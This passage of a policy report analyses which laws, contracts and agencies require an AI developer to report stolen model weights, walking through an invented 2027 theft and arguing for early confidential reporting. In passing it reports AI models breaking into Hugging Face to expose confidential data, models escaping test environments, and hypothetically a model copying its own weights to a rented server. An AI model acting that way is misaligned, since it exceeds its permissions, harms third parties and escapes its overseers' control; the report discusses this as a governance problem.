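The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would close much of this gap for hosts. It would extend reporting to significant incidents that affect the security of systems without interrupting service, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Cloud providers, managed service providers and data-centre operators would have to send the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a full report within 72 hours. They would then have to identify the customers the incident had probably harmed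 and tell them.

That last duty would help a developer whose weights were stolen from a British server. The host would have to tell the developer, because the theft harms the developer even if its service still works. A developer that ran its own large data centre in Britain might also have to report the theft itself. The government's bill, as introduced, covered data centres of 10 megawatts or more that a company uses only for itself.

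The bill is not yet law. The government introduced it in 2025, and *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had been in development for more than five years. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on December 7.

On October 19 the government proposed a late amendment that directly concerns AI companies. It is meant to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents occur and prevent repeats, with the details to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Inspection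 powers alone would not oblige a developer to report a theft, but the later regulations could. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British AI regulation.

### Export control

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department published its AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most capable models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone can download and eased the requirement for companies from close allies. On May 13, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. It promised a replacement, but no general control on weights appears to have followed.

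Even if the rule had survived, it would have done little to get thefts reported, because it gave developers no general duty to report them. An export licence is permission to send something abroad. If a thief copies weights to a foreign server, it is the thief, not the developer, who has exported them without a licence.

A developer might still worry that its own carelessness had contributed to a violation of other export rules. It could then make a voluntary self-disclosure, an account of a possible violation that a company gives the Commerce Department in the hope of a lower penalty. No law requires one, but in 2023 the department announced that it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a higher penalty.

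Models built for weapons can fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control military technical data. Anyone who knows, or has reason to know, that such data has been transferred to China, Russia or another embargoed country must inform the State Department immediately. This duty would probably apply if Chinese hackers stole a model that a contractor had built to guide missiles. It falls on anyone who knows of the transfer, not only on the person who made it, which weakens the objection that "transfer" implies a willing sender. Few frontier models are military technical data, so the duty would cover only a small share of possible thefts.

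### What the host must tell the developer

Developers keep many of their weights on other companies' machines, so their legal deadlines may depend on private contracts with those companies. In their published standard terms, the largest cloud companies promise less than a developer might assume.

Google Cloud and Microsoft both promise to tell a customer promptly about a security breach that exposes "customer data". Google's definition covers whatever the customer puts into the service, and Microsoft's expressly includes software, so both should cover a file of weights. Amazon also promises notice without undue delay in its standard data-processing addendum, but the addendum defines customer data as personal data that the customer has uploaded. A developer relying on it would have to show that its weights contain personal data, which it would normally prefer to deny. Frontier developers spend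 billions of dollars with these companies and surely negotiate their own terms, but those contracts are mostly secret. Smaller developers are more likely to depend on the standard terms.

Even the wider promises are limited. Google's, for example, covers only breaches of Google's own security. If a thief logs in with a password stolen from one of the developer's engineers, the host's security has worked as designed, so the host can argue that it owes no notice. Hosts often warn customers about suspicious logins, but usually as a service rather than a contractual duty.

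The developer may also owe notice to its cloud host. Google's terms require customers to promptly report unauthorised use of their accounts. A host has reason to want this notice, since an intruder in one customer's account may be looking for a way into others.

A developer's business customers can expect even less. Under the standard data-processing terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer must notify a customer of a breach that affects the customer's personal data, but not of the theft of the model itself. A bank that has built its fraud detection on a model might well want to know that criminals can now study the same model offline and practise evading it, but it would have to negotiate for that right. A large customer could ask for a clause such as this: "The supplier shall notify the customer within 72 hours of any unauthorised access to the weights of a model that the customer uses."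 The clause would not cover unreleased models, since the customer does not use them, and the developer would probably insist on confidentiality.

### Insurers

A developer with cyber insurance usually has to tell its insurer about an incident as soon as practicable, and often before it hires lawyers or investigators at the insurer's expense. A developer that fails to do so can lose its cover. Many policies pay only for claims that the developer reports during the policy period or shortly afterwards, and courts tend to enforce those limits strictly.

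Developers have less incentive to notify an insurer about stolen weights than about stolen customer data, because many cyber policies exclude the value of stolen trade secrets. Under such a policy, the developer could recover the cost of the investigation and perhaps of later lawsuits, but not the value of the model. A company with ample cash might decide that this recovery doesn't justify telling an outsider about the theft.

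The developer would have to decide again whether to disclose the theft when it renewed its policy, because insurers ask applicants about past incidents. A false answer can let the insurer cancel the policy retroactively. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy because the manufacturer had misdescribed its login security, and the manufacturer soon agreed. Insurers normally keep reports of a theft confidential, so notifying them seldom helps anyone outside the contract.

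### Calling the police

American companies have no general duty to tell the FBI or the police that someone has stolen their trade secrets. OpenAI therefore broke no such duty by not telling the FBI about the 2023 intrusion into its systems.

Under the federal law against "misprision of felony", a person who knows of a federal felony, such as trade secret theft, commits a crime if they fail to report it and also take an active step to hide it. Courts have long held that silence alone is not enough, but a company that deletes logs or pays a thief to sign a false statement goes beyond silence.

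In 2016 two hackers took data about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Joe Sullivan, then Uber's security chief, arranged to pay them $100,000 in bitcoin through a programme meant for honest researchers, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony, and of obstructing a federal investigation into Uber's security. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. A developer that paid a thief in the same way to keep quiet about stolen weights would run a similar risk, at least under the misprision law.

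Companies still have practical reasons to call the FBI. It can get warrants for servers that the victim cannot reach, ask foreign police for help, and sometimes tell the victim who the thief is. Knowing this helps the company decide what to do, since a criminal who wants money calls for a different response than an intelligence service that wants the model. Prompt action also supports a later lawsuit, because a trade secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that reports voluntarily to CISA can have its information protected from public disclosure, as Mascellino notes, and CISA may use the details to warn other likely targets.

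The company also has reasons to hesitate. It loses some control over the timing of any announcement, since investigators may ask it to keep quiet or a prosecutor may bring charges in open court. A trial can expose embarrassing facts about its security, even if the judge protects the secret itself. If the suspected thief is a senior researcher, the company may prefer a quiet settlement that gets the copies back. American law generally leaves that choice to the company, as long as it hides nothing from investigators and no other rule applies.

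## How do the deadlines run in a single theft?

If a released model were stolen, a large American developer would at first report mainly to European authorities and its investors. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would require no report until the theft had injured somebody. The hypothetical case below lists the reports in order and shows how much they depend on what the developer knew on each day.

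### An invented theft in March 2027

The developer has shares listed in the United States, exceeds every size threshold, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and sells its models in Europe. On Monday, March 1, 2027, its security staff notice a large outbound transfer they cannot explain. On Friday, March 5, they confirm that someone copied the weights of a released model and the chat logs of some users in the EU. On Monday, March 8, the company decides that the theft is material. On Tuesday, June 1, it learns that the stolen model contributed to an injury.

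Some further assumptions keep the case simple. The developer has its European headquarters in one EU country and trained the model recently enough that the AI Act's grace period for older models does not apply. The thief took no American's data and reached no system that held defence information. The table leaves out private contracts, such as the developer's insurance policy, and the American critical-infrastructure rule, which was not in force in early December 2026. If that rule applied by March, it would add a report to CISA, due on March 8.

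| Due by | Report | Recipient | Trigger | Arises in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, March 6 | NIS2 early warning, if the developer counts as a cloud provider | National cybersecurity team or regulator | Awareness on March 5 of the theft of a trade secret | March |
| Monday, March 8 | Fuller NIS2 notification, on the same condition | Same | Same | March |
| Monday, March 8 | GDPR breach notice | Data-protection authority | Awareness on March 5 that someone copied chat logs | March |
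| No fixed date, but without undue delay | GDPR notice to individuals | Users whose chats the thief copied | High risk to those users | March |
| Wednesday, March 10 | First report under the Code of Practice | EU AI Office | Awareness on March 5 that someone copied the weights | March |
| Friday, March 12 | Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | SEC and the public | Decision on March 8 that the theft is material | March |
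| Wednesday, April 7, then every four weeks | Updates under the Code | EU AI Office | The incident remains unresolved | March |
| Thursday, April 8 | Final NIS2 report | National cybersecurity team or regulator | One month since the fuller notification | March |
| Wednesday, June 2 | 24-hour disclosure under the three state AI laws, if more people are in imminent danger | Police or another public-safety authority | Discovery of the danger on June 1 | June |
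| Friday, June 4 | New York incident report | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Reasonable belief on June 1 that the theft led to an injury | June |
| Friday, June 4 | Illinois incident report | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Same | June |
| Monday, June 7 | Amended Form 8-K, if the first left the theft's impact open and the injury settles it | SEC and the public | Determination on June 1 of the missing information | June |
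| Wednesday, June 16 | California incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Discovery on June 1 that the theft led to an injury | June |
| Wednesday, June 16 | Report under the Code of serious harm to health | EU AI Office | Awareness on June 1 of the model's involvement | June |

The first European deadlines are tight because the developer confirms the theft on a Friday, which leaves only one working day after that to prepare the GDPR notice. A developer with no European establishment might have to notify several authorities that weekend. Appointing a legal representative in one country would not reduce that number, as Digital Policy Alert explains in its note on the regulators' guidelines.

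The AI Office could learn of the injury before any of the three states. If the developer sends its first report on March 10 and the incident stays unresolved, its third update is due on June 2, one day after the news of the injury. The Code of Practice lets a signatory include similar incidents in its reports on the first incident if they occur within the reporting period, so the developer might not need a separate report in June. If it had already closed the matter in April, it would have until June 16 to report the injury, or until June 11 if the victim had died.

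Which reports the developer owes also depends on how badly the victim was hurt. If the injury were only a sprained wrist, the developer would owe the three state reports but no new European one.

### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows what happens to each duty when one fact changes and the others stay the same.

| Report | Original case | No chat logs taken | Model never released | Company unlisted |
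|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-protection authority | Due | Doubtful | Due | Due |
| Affected users | Due if the risk is high | Very unlikely | Due if the risk is high | Due if the risk is high |
| EU AI Office, March | Due on the Commission's reading | Due on the Commission's reading | Doubtful | Due on the Commission's reading |
| National authority under NIS2 | Due from a cloud provider | Due from a cloud provider | Due from a cloud provider | Due from a cloud provider |
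| SEC and the public | Due | Due | Due | Not due |
| Three states, June | Due | Due | Due, but New York's only with a link to that state | Due |

If the theft had not included the chat logs, and the developer's tests had extracted no personal data from the weights, the developer might owe no notice under the GDPR. It would still notify the AI Office and the investors on the same dates.

If the developer had never released the model, whether it had to report the theft to the AI Office would depend on how closely the model was tied to a product or service on the EU market. The developer would still have to file with the SEC, and the theft might matter even more to investors, because the thief would have taken the company's next product.

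The states may already know something about an unreleased model. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have similar rules. These summaries cover the developer's own use of the model, so they need not mention a theft.

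An unlisted company would not have to file with the SEC, and an SEC filing is the only report in the case that the public is certain to see. Affected users might still get letters, but a letter about stolen chats need not mention the stolen model. The other March reports would go to authorities that normally keep them confidential.

No single change removes every duty, but all three together nearly do. Suppose a thief takes only an unreleased research model from a private company, and the model is unrelated to any product in Europe. Two duties might remain in March. NIS2 would apply if the company counted as a cloud provider, and the GDPR would require a notice if someone could probably extract personal data from the weights and put people at risk. If the company sells only a simple chatbot and its tests found no such data, it does not have to notify any authority, even if the stolen model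 is the most capable it has trained.

The company could lawfully stay silent only until June 1, because the California and Illinois laws also cover unreleased models. If it had trained the model with fewer than 10^26 operations, it would owe no state report in June either.

### What the developer knew, and when

In a real investigation, the developer would have trouble determining when these deadlines start. Engineers might find a strange connection one day, a gap in the logs on another and a copied folder a week later. The rules also require different degrees of knowledge, so the same evidence can start one deadline but not another.

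The Code requires the least certainty, since a reasonable suspicion is enough. If the transfer on March 1 came from a machine that stored only weights, and its size matched the model's file, the developer could hardly deny having a reasonable suspicion that day. Its first report would then be due on Saturday, March 6, instead of March 10. If the transfer came from a server that many teams used for various purposes, March 5 is the more natural starting date.

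The GDPR's 72 hours start only once the developer is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). The recitals to the EU's 2024 regulation on NIS2 incidents also refer to reasonable certainty, but that a significant incident has occurred. Suppose the engineers confirmed the theft of the weights on March 5 but did not find the copied chat logs until March 12. The GDPR deadline would move to March 15, while the NIS2 and AI Office deadlines would stay the same. If the weights themselves contained personal data, however, the 72 hours would have started on March 5.

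The company has more influence over the SEC's deadline than over the others, because that deadline starts when the company decides the theft is material.

Slow forensic work postpones most of the deadlines, within limits. If the developer needed until Friday, March 19 to confirm both thefts, its GDPR notice would be due on March 22. But under the GDPR, a company should also have measures in place to establish quickly whether a breach has occurred, and an authority could ask why the work took nearly three weeks. A long investigation helps the developer even less under the Code, because it would probably have formed a reasonable suspicion well before it confirmed the thefts.

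A company that lacks evidence can more easily justify an incomplete report than a late one. The GDPR lets a company notify in phases, the SEC accepts a later amendment, and all three state laws allow amended reports. The firm act legal describes the European AI duty as a duty to report what the provider knows, "not to know the unknowable immediately". It adds that the Commission wants providers to start tracking relevant information before any incident, because such evidence is scattered and easily lost.

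Missing logs would not remove many of the March duties either. If the thief had deleted the records of the transfer, the developer could still have to report under the Code, NIS2 and the SEC's rule, because none of them requires proof that the weights were copied.

The gaps matter more in June, because the state duties depend on a causal link that the developer may be unable to establish. Suppose the police call on June 1 to say that a suspect's computer holds a file of about the right size. If they share the file, the developer can compare its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents, with that of the original. A match would show within minutes that the file is a copy. But if someone has retrained the copy even slightly, the fingerprints will differ, and the engineers will have to compare the weights directly. If the suspect used the model through someone else's website,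 there may be no file to compare.

If the engineers found the link only on June 21, the deadlines in the three states could differ considerably. New York and Illinois count from when the developer has facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. If the call from the police supplied those facts, the reports were due on June 4; if not, they were due on June 24. California counts from "discovering" the incident, so the developer could argue that its deadline was July 6 rather than June 16. A cautious company would report after the call and amend the report later, since there is no penalty for reporting too early.

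### Who can read the reports

The most detailed reports in this case are confidential, and the public one, the SEC filing, can give fairly little detail. According to Paul, Weiss' *The DOJ, FBI Release Guidance Regarding New Form 8-K Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, the SEC form does not require a company to disclose whether the incident is ongoing or whether it has fixed the problem. The filing must still describe the material aspects of the theft, and anyone, including the thief, can read it within minutes.

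The AI Office would receive the chain of events and the developer's recommendations, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The article still allows European authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, and the Commission may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. The Commission could probably warn other developers about a weakness without naming the victim, although the Act doesn't specifically require it to.

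NIS2 gives the authorities a clearer power to publish. After consulting the company, the national authority may tell the public about a significant incident, or order the company to do so, if this is needed to prevent or deal with an incident or is otherwise in the public interest. A developer that counts as a cloud provider therefore cannot be sure that its report will stay private.

Reports to the state offices are exempt from public-records requests in all three states, but the offices may pass them on. In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Under the reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, they are to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security when they do. The Illinois General Assembly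 used nearly the same words.

New York's office has more discretion. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), it may send a report to other governmental entities. It may also consider those same risks but, unlike the other two states, doesn't have to. It must, however, consider sending the report to the state attorney general, who can sue the developer.

None of the three laws expressly lets a state office send the report to other developers, who might have the same weakness. The office could pass the report to a federal agency, which might then warn those developers.

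Each state will also publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. California must start in January 2027, New York in January 2028 and Illinois in January 2029. The June 2027 incident would probably appear in California's summary the following January. If no other model was stolen in 2027, anyone who had read the March SEC filing could guess the company's name.

A state may learn of a theft even if the developer does not report it. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially through the California office's website, and the other two laws also provide for such reports. An outside researcher who recognised the stolen model online could use these channels, although the state might conclude that no reportable incident had yet occurred.

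### When one report forces another

On March 8 the developer would send a European authority its written GDPR notice of the theft and also decide whether the theft was material. If the notice described a serious loss, the developer would find it hard to argue to the SEC later that it had needed several more weeks to judge materiality. The notice is good evidence of what the developer knew, though it does not start the SEC's deadline.

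Letters to users could bring the SEC filing forward. If the developer wrote to thousands of Europeans on March 9, somebody would probably post the letter online that day, and investors would read about the stolen chats three days before the developer had to tell them about the stolen model. The developer would have a strong reason to file on March 9 as well, because people who bought its shares during those three days without knowing about the stolen model might sue.

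Once the SEC filing is public, every other regulator can compare it with what the developer has sent them. If the developer sent no report on March 10 because it had decided the AI Act did not cover a theft without victims, it should expect a question from the AI Office soon after March 12. European authorities also pass information to each other directly. For example, an authority supervising a company under NIS2 must tell the data-protection authority if it finds a security failing that could have led to a personal data breach.

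A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) warns that regulators in different member states may bring parallel proceedings once a company has filed a notification. In this case, several regulators could investigate the same theft, examining the security of the personal data, the protection of the model and the resilience of the cloud service.

The proposed Digital Omnibus would only partly simplify the paperwork. CMS's *The EU's digital omnibus* lists the GDPR and NIS2, but not the AI Act, among the laws that the Commission's single reporting channel would cover. The developer could perhaps combine its two March 8 reports, but it would still write separately to the AI Office and the SEC.

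The reports need not match in every detail, because the recipients ask about different things. A conglomerate could truthfully tell investors that a theft would barely affect its revenue and tell the AI Office that the stolen model is dangerous. But a developer takes a legal risk if it describes the same fact differently in two reports. Suppose it told the AI Office that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but described the stolen file in its SEC filing as "older research material" with little potential for misuse. Shareholders could sue over the filing if the theft later hurt the share price, and a state attorney general could treat the same words as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The Illinois law exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances, but the report to the AI Office would be strong evidence against that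 defence.

An exemption from public-records law stops a journalist from getting the developer's report from the state, but it doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the developer to give its own copy to an opponent in a lawsuit. A sensible company would keep one dated record of what it knew and draft every report from it.

Honest early statements can also turn out to be wrong. If the developer had told investors on March 12 that it expected no misuse of the model, the injury in June would make that prediction look wrong, though making it would not necessarily have been unlawful. Banking and securities trade groups have asked the SEC to explicitly protect forward-looking statements about cybersecurity (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). Until the SEC does so, a company will be tempted to write as little as possible about what may happen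 next.

### Delays for law enforcement

Investigators sometimes want a victim to keep quiet while they watch the thief. In this case, only two of the duties have a recognised way for the developer to keep quiet, and under both it must still tell at least one authority about the theft.

The SEC filing can be postponed, as F5's was in 2025, but a request from a local detective or an FBI agent is not enough. Under the Department of Justice's *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations* (2023), a company that believes disclosure may be dangerous should contact the FBI immediately and concisely describe the facts behind that belief. The FBI also asks for the date and time the company decided the incident was material, and it may refuse a request that did not come promptly afterward. The developer would therefore need to call by March 8 and have the decision by March 12. It could safely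 call earlier, since SEC staff have said that consulting the Justice Department does not by itself make an incident material.

*SEC Cyber Reporting Mandates*, written by lawyers with government experience, predicted that this narrow procedure would be of little use to many victims. A separate SEC rule may matter more to a developer that works with intelligence agencies. It prohibits the disclosure of classified information and overrides the cybersecurity rules, according to Mondaq's *Corp Fin Issues New CDIs on Delaying Form 8-Ks*. The developer could leave classified details out of the filing without asking the Attorney General, but it would still have to disclose the rest.

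The second is the GDPR notice to users. Under the regulators' guidelines, a company may postpone telling individuals, on the advice of the police, if an early announcement would harm an investigation. The notice to the data-protection authority is still due within 72 hours. If the thief had also taken Americans' identity numbers, the breach laws of California and New York would let the police delay the letters to those people.

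The other rules in the case have no such provision. The Code permits late reports only "in exceptional circumstances", which might include an urgent request from the police. NIS2 has no exception for investigations. The three state AI laws have none either, perhaps because their reports are confidential and so less likely to alert a suspect.

A disclosure delay granted in one country can therefore be hard to maintain when notification duties still apply in another. If the Attorney General granted the full initial 30-day delay, the developer's SEC filing could wait until about April 11. The AI Office would still expect a report by March 10, and the European users might still get their letters. The developer could truthfully tell those users about the chat logs without mentioning the weights, but it would have to avoid leading investors who read the letter to conclude that the thief had taken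 nothing else.

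## Should the law require a report before anyone is harmed?

The law should probably require a report before anyone is harmed, provided the report is confidential and the first version is short. An authority that learns of a theft only after someone is injured has lost the time when it could have done the most about it. Early reporting has drawbacks, but most of them come from long reports, too many recipients or poor secrecy. Legislators can fix those problems without delaying the report until someone is hurt. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for a report within five days of a theft.

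### The case for reporting every theft

Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that developers should have to report model theft even if it has caused no harm. They wrote the paper for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They argue that developers understand their models and the risks far better than governments do, and may be reluctant to volunteer bad news. They think a law that covers only deaths or enormous damage adds little, because the government and the public would hear of such events anyway.

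Suppose the law requires a developer to report stolen weights only after someone is harmed. If a person falls ill from a poison made with the help of a stolen model, the hospital and the police will know about the illness first. The developer may learn from the police that it must now report the theft, and its report will tell a state office about an injury that other officials have been investigating for days. Those officials lacked the news that somebody had copied the model, which would have been more useful before the poisoning.

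Arnold and Llerena also object to reporting conditions that nobody can check without an investigation. They make this point about deceptive models, but it applies to theft too. How dangerous a theft is depends largely on who has the copy. A developer can study its own logs, while an intelligence agency may recognise the attacker's methods or see the model offered for sale. If the law requires a report only after harm is proven, the developer has to establish the harm alone, when an early report would have helped both it and the agency investigate.

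Governments can also do more in the first days than later. Copying a model may take only hours, but the thief still has to find enough chips to run it and may want to retrain it to stop refusing requests. In that time:

- The police could ask the company that hosts the receiving server to preserve it or take it offline.
- Cloud providers could look for new customers running a model of that size.
- An agency could warn other developers that use the same vulnerable software.
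- If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could run its own copy to find them first, and an agency could get the results to hospitals and power companies.

None of these measures would get the stolen weights back. If a foreign intelligence service keeps the copy in its own data centre, the first two would achieve nothing, although the others would still help. Early notice is probably most useful when a criminal group has the model but has not yet passed it on. A developer could take some of these steps on its own, but it cannot get a warrant, and it has commercial reasons not to tell its rivals that its security failed.

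### False alarms and early mistakes

Security staff at a large company see suspicious events all the time. If the law covered every "unauthorised access" to weights, the developer might have to report that an employee opened a folder of checkpoints without permission, or that a faulty script copied weights to the wrong internal server. It would also have to report while its facts were least reliable. Fireworks AI at first reported no evidence that intruders had reached customers' models, and corrected this about five weeks later. An office that receives many such reports may stop reading them closely, and a government that acts on a mistaken one could blame the wrong country.

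The number of reports is unlikely to be a problem, because very few companies train frontier models. If 15 developers each sent one false alarm a month, the authority would receive 180 a year. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, expected its proposed rule on critical infrastructure to produce more than 200,000 reports over about a decade.

Careful wording can exclude most trivial cases. A legislator could require a report when a developer reasonably believes that anyone has copied the weights without permission, or that an outsider has reached them. This would exclude an employee who opened the wrong folder but include an intruder who deleted the logs that could have proved copying. A rule limited to proven copying would miss that intruder. Arnold and Llerena want the agency to have a narrow power to refine the list of reportable events by regulation, since some events will matter less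 once people understand them.

Definitions can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed framework for testing models before release, warns that "critical safety incident" could prove as hard to define as the incidents companies must report under the critical-infrastructure act. Four years after Congress passed that act, nobody has settled which incidents those are. Theft of weights is at least easier to define than deception or loss of control, because it depends on whether the file left the developer's systems, even if the developer cannot prove whether it did.

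### The burden on the people responding

The engineers who can explain an intrusion are usually the ones trying to stop it, so answering a regulator's questions takes them away from that work while the thief may still be inside the network. Lawyers will also want to check each sentence of the report, because it could become evidence.

Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice when a fuller report would interfere with the response, followed by the details once the event is resolved or officials ask for them. For a theft of weights, the notice could be as short as the company's name, the model, the date of discovery and a telephone number. The stolen copy may never be recovered, so a fixed deadline for the full report, such as 30 days after the notice, would work better than waiting for the matter to be resolved.

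Some companies also object to the cost. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a 2025 letter in which OpenAI warned Governor Newsom, before SB 53 became law, about compliance burdens on small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told the same reporter that stricter rules could become a "moat" protecting established developers. Both arguments have some force against rules that require constant monitoring or expensive security. They have little force against a short notice, which costs almost nothing unless a theft occurs and which any company that can pay for more than 10^26 training operations can afford to send.

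An earlier federal draft also drew industry criticism for its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft required incident reports as well, but the critics were objecting to much heavier duties than a notice of theft.

### Too many reports

In the invented theft of March 2027, the developer could owe notices to four authorities within a week of confirming the theft: a national cybersecurity authority, a data-protection authority, the AI Office and the SEC. If California, New York and Illinois removed their injury conditions without coordinating, the developer would have to notify at least three more. The deadlines would also differ. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that existing frameworks range from a flat 72 hours to tiered schedules.

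Duplication is an old complaint about cybersecurity rules. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. To reduce the overlap, the critical-infrastructure act lets a company skip its report to CISA if it has already sent substantially similar information to another federal agency that has an agreement to share it with CISA.

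SB 53 includes a way to avoid duplicate reports, though California has hardly needed it so far. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead, even if it doesn't require a report to California. If Congress required developers to report every theft, one notice to a federal agency could satisfy both governments.

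In its 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not accept this. If it had, companies that relied on the Code would have had to report stolen weights within five days to the EU rather than to California.

### Keeping the reports secret

A useful report of a theft might name the developer, the model and the software flaw that let the thief in, and those details could help another thief. State emergency offices deal mostly with fires, floods and earthquakes, and rarely have to keep information from a foreign intelligence service. Even CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was breached in January 2024, when hackers got into a system that held chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but warned the companies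 that they might have seen it.

SB 53's protection for sensitive reports has a gap. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports about developers' internal use of frontier models to staff with "a specific need to know". The provision, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, does not mention reports of critical safety incidents, although some of those will also concern internal use. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but that exemption does not limit how many officials can open them.

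One remedy is to leave the technical details out of the first notice. The developer could keep them on its own systems and show them to officials in person. Another is to send the reports to a federal agency with classified networks and cleared staff. Arnold and Llerena favour a large federal role for incidents that affect national security, because states often lack the resources and expertise.

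They also want officials to share what they learn with governors, legislatures, allied governments and vulnerable companies, but each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. The agency could reduce that risk by describing the weakness without naming the victim. That should be enough for other developers to check their own systems, though there are so few frontier developers that some recipients might guess who the victim was.

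### The incentive not to look

A duty that begins when a company discovers a theft gives the company a reason not to look for one. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with risk assessments, which a company may skip or do badly if it has to report only what they find and the law sets no minimum standard for them. A law on theft would therefore work better if it also required developers to log access to their weights and keep the logs for a fixed time.

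LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that current state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Evidence matters more for theft than for most incidents, because a theft may leave no trace except in the logs.

Legislators could also reduce the legal risk of reporting honestly. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, people in American aviation who promptly and voluntarily report near misses are almost always immune from discipline. The critical-infrastructure act gives companies a narrower protection. A report to CISA, and any document a company creates solely to prepare it, cannot be used as evidence in court. An AI law could copy that rule. Shareholders and victims could still sue over the theft and use the developer's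 ordinary records as evidence, but not the report.

### What California may change

The simplest way to make theft alone reportable under SB 53 would be to delete "that results in death or bodily injury" from the item on model weights, as Counsel Stack reproduces it. No prominent proposal in California appears to ask for exactly this, although several would expand reporting in other ways.

OpenAI's August request would leave most thefts of weights unreported. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation. The request covers only incidents in which a model could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential data, as OpenAI's own models did to Hugging Face. It would not cover a person stealing OpenAI's weights, because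 the thief is not a model and OpenAI is not a third party.

OpenAI's definition would cover one unusual kind of theft, in which a model under test at one company broke into a competitor's systems and copied the competitor's weights, because the model would have taken a third party's confidential information. The company whose model did it would have to report the theft, but the victim still would not. The definition would not cover a model that sent its own weights to a rented server, unless the model broke into somebody else's computer to store them.

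The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from circumventing internal controls. That might prevent some thefts, but it would not require companies to report any to the state. In making the request, the company acknowledged that a model can be dangerous before its release. The Next Web reports that Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed this because the idea is still new to many policymakers.

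After the Hugging Face incident, Pho reported Senator Scott Wiener's complaint that the governor should have signed the broader SB 1047 in 2024. That complaint applies even more clearly to theft. The bill's test was whether the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Returning to that test would be better than waiting for an injury, but the developer would still have to judge the risk before it knew who had the model. Requiring a report of every theft would remove the need for that judgement.

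On October 27, 2026, a California Assembly committee questioned experts and company executives about SB 53 and about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said lawmakers would introduce a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as they were back in session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

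Newsom's administration made its own recommendations on November 18, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. They include expanding the reporting of safety incidents and giving the state power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement, does not specify which further incidents developers would have to report. It gives dozens of recent escapes from test environments as the reason for acting, so the new duties could easily cover escapes without changing the rule on theft. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will decide whether to sign any bill.

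The Carnegie report by Ziosi and a dozen others, published eight days earlier, supports early reporting in principle. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act too soon and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence, but a law that requires a report only after someone is hurt produces no evidence about how often thieves succeed. The report also includes how to sort incoming incident information among the choices California must make early. That choice would become more important if the state removed the injury condition, because officials would have to separate real thefts from false alarms.

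### The bills in Congress

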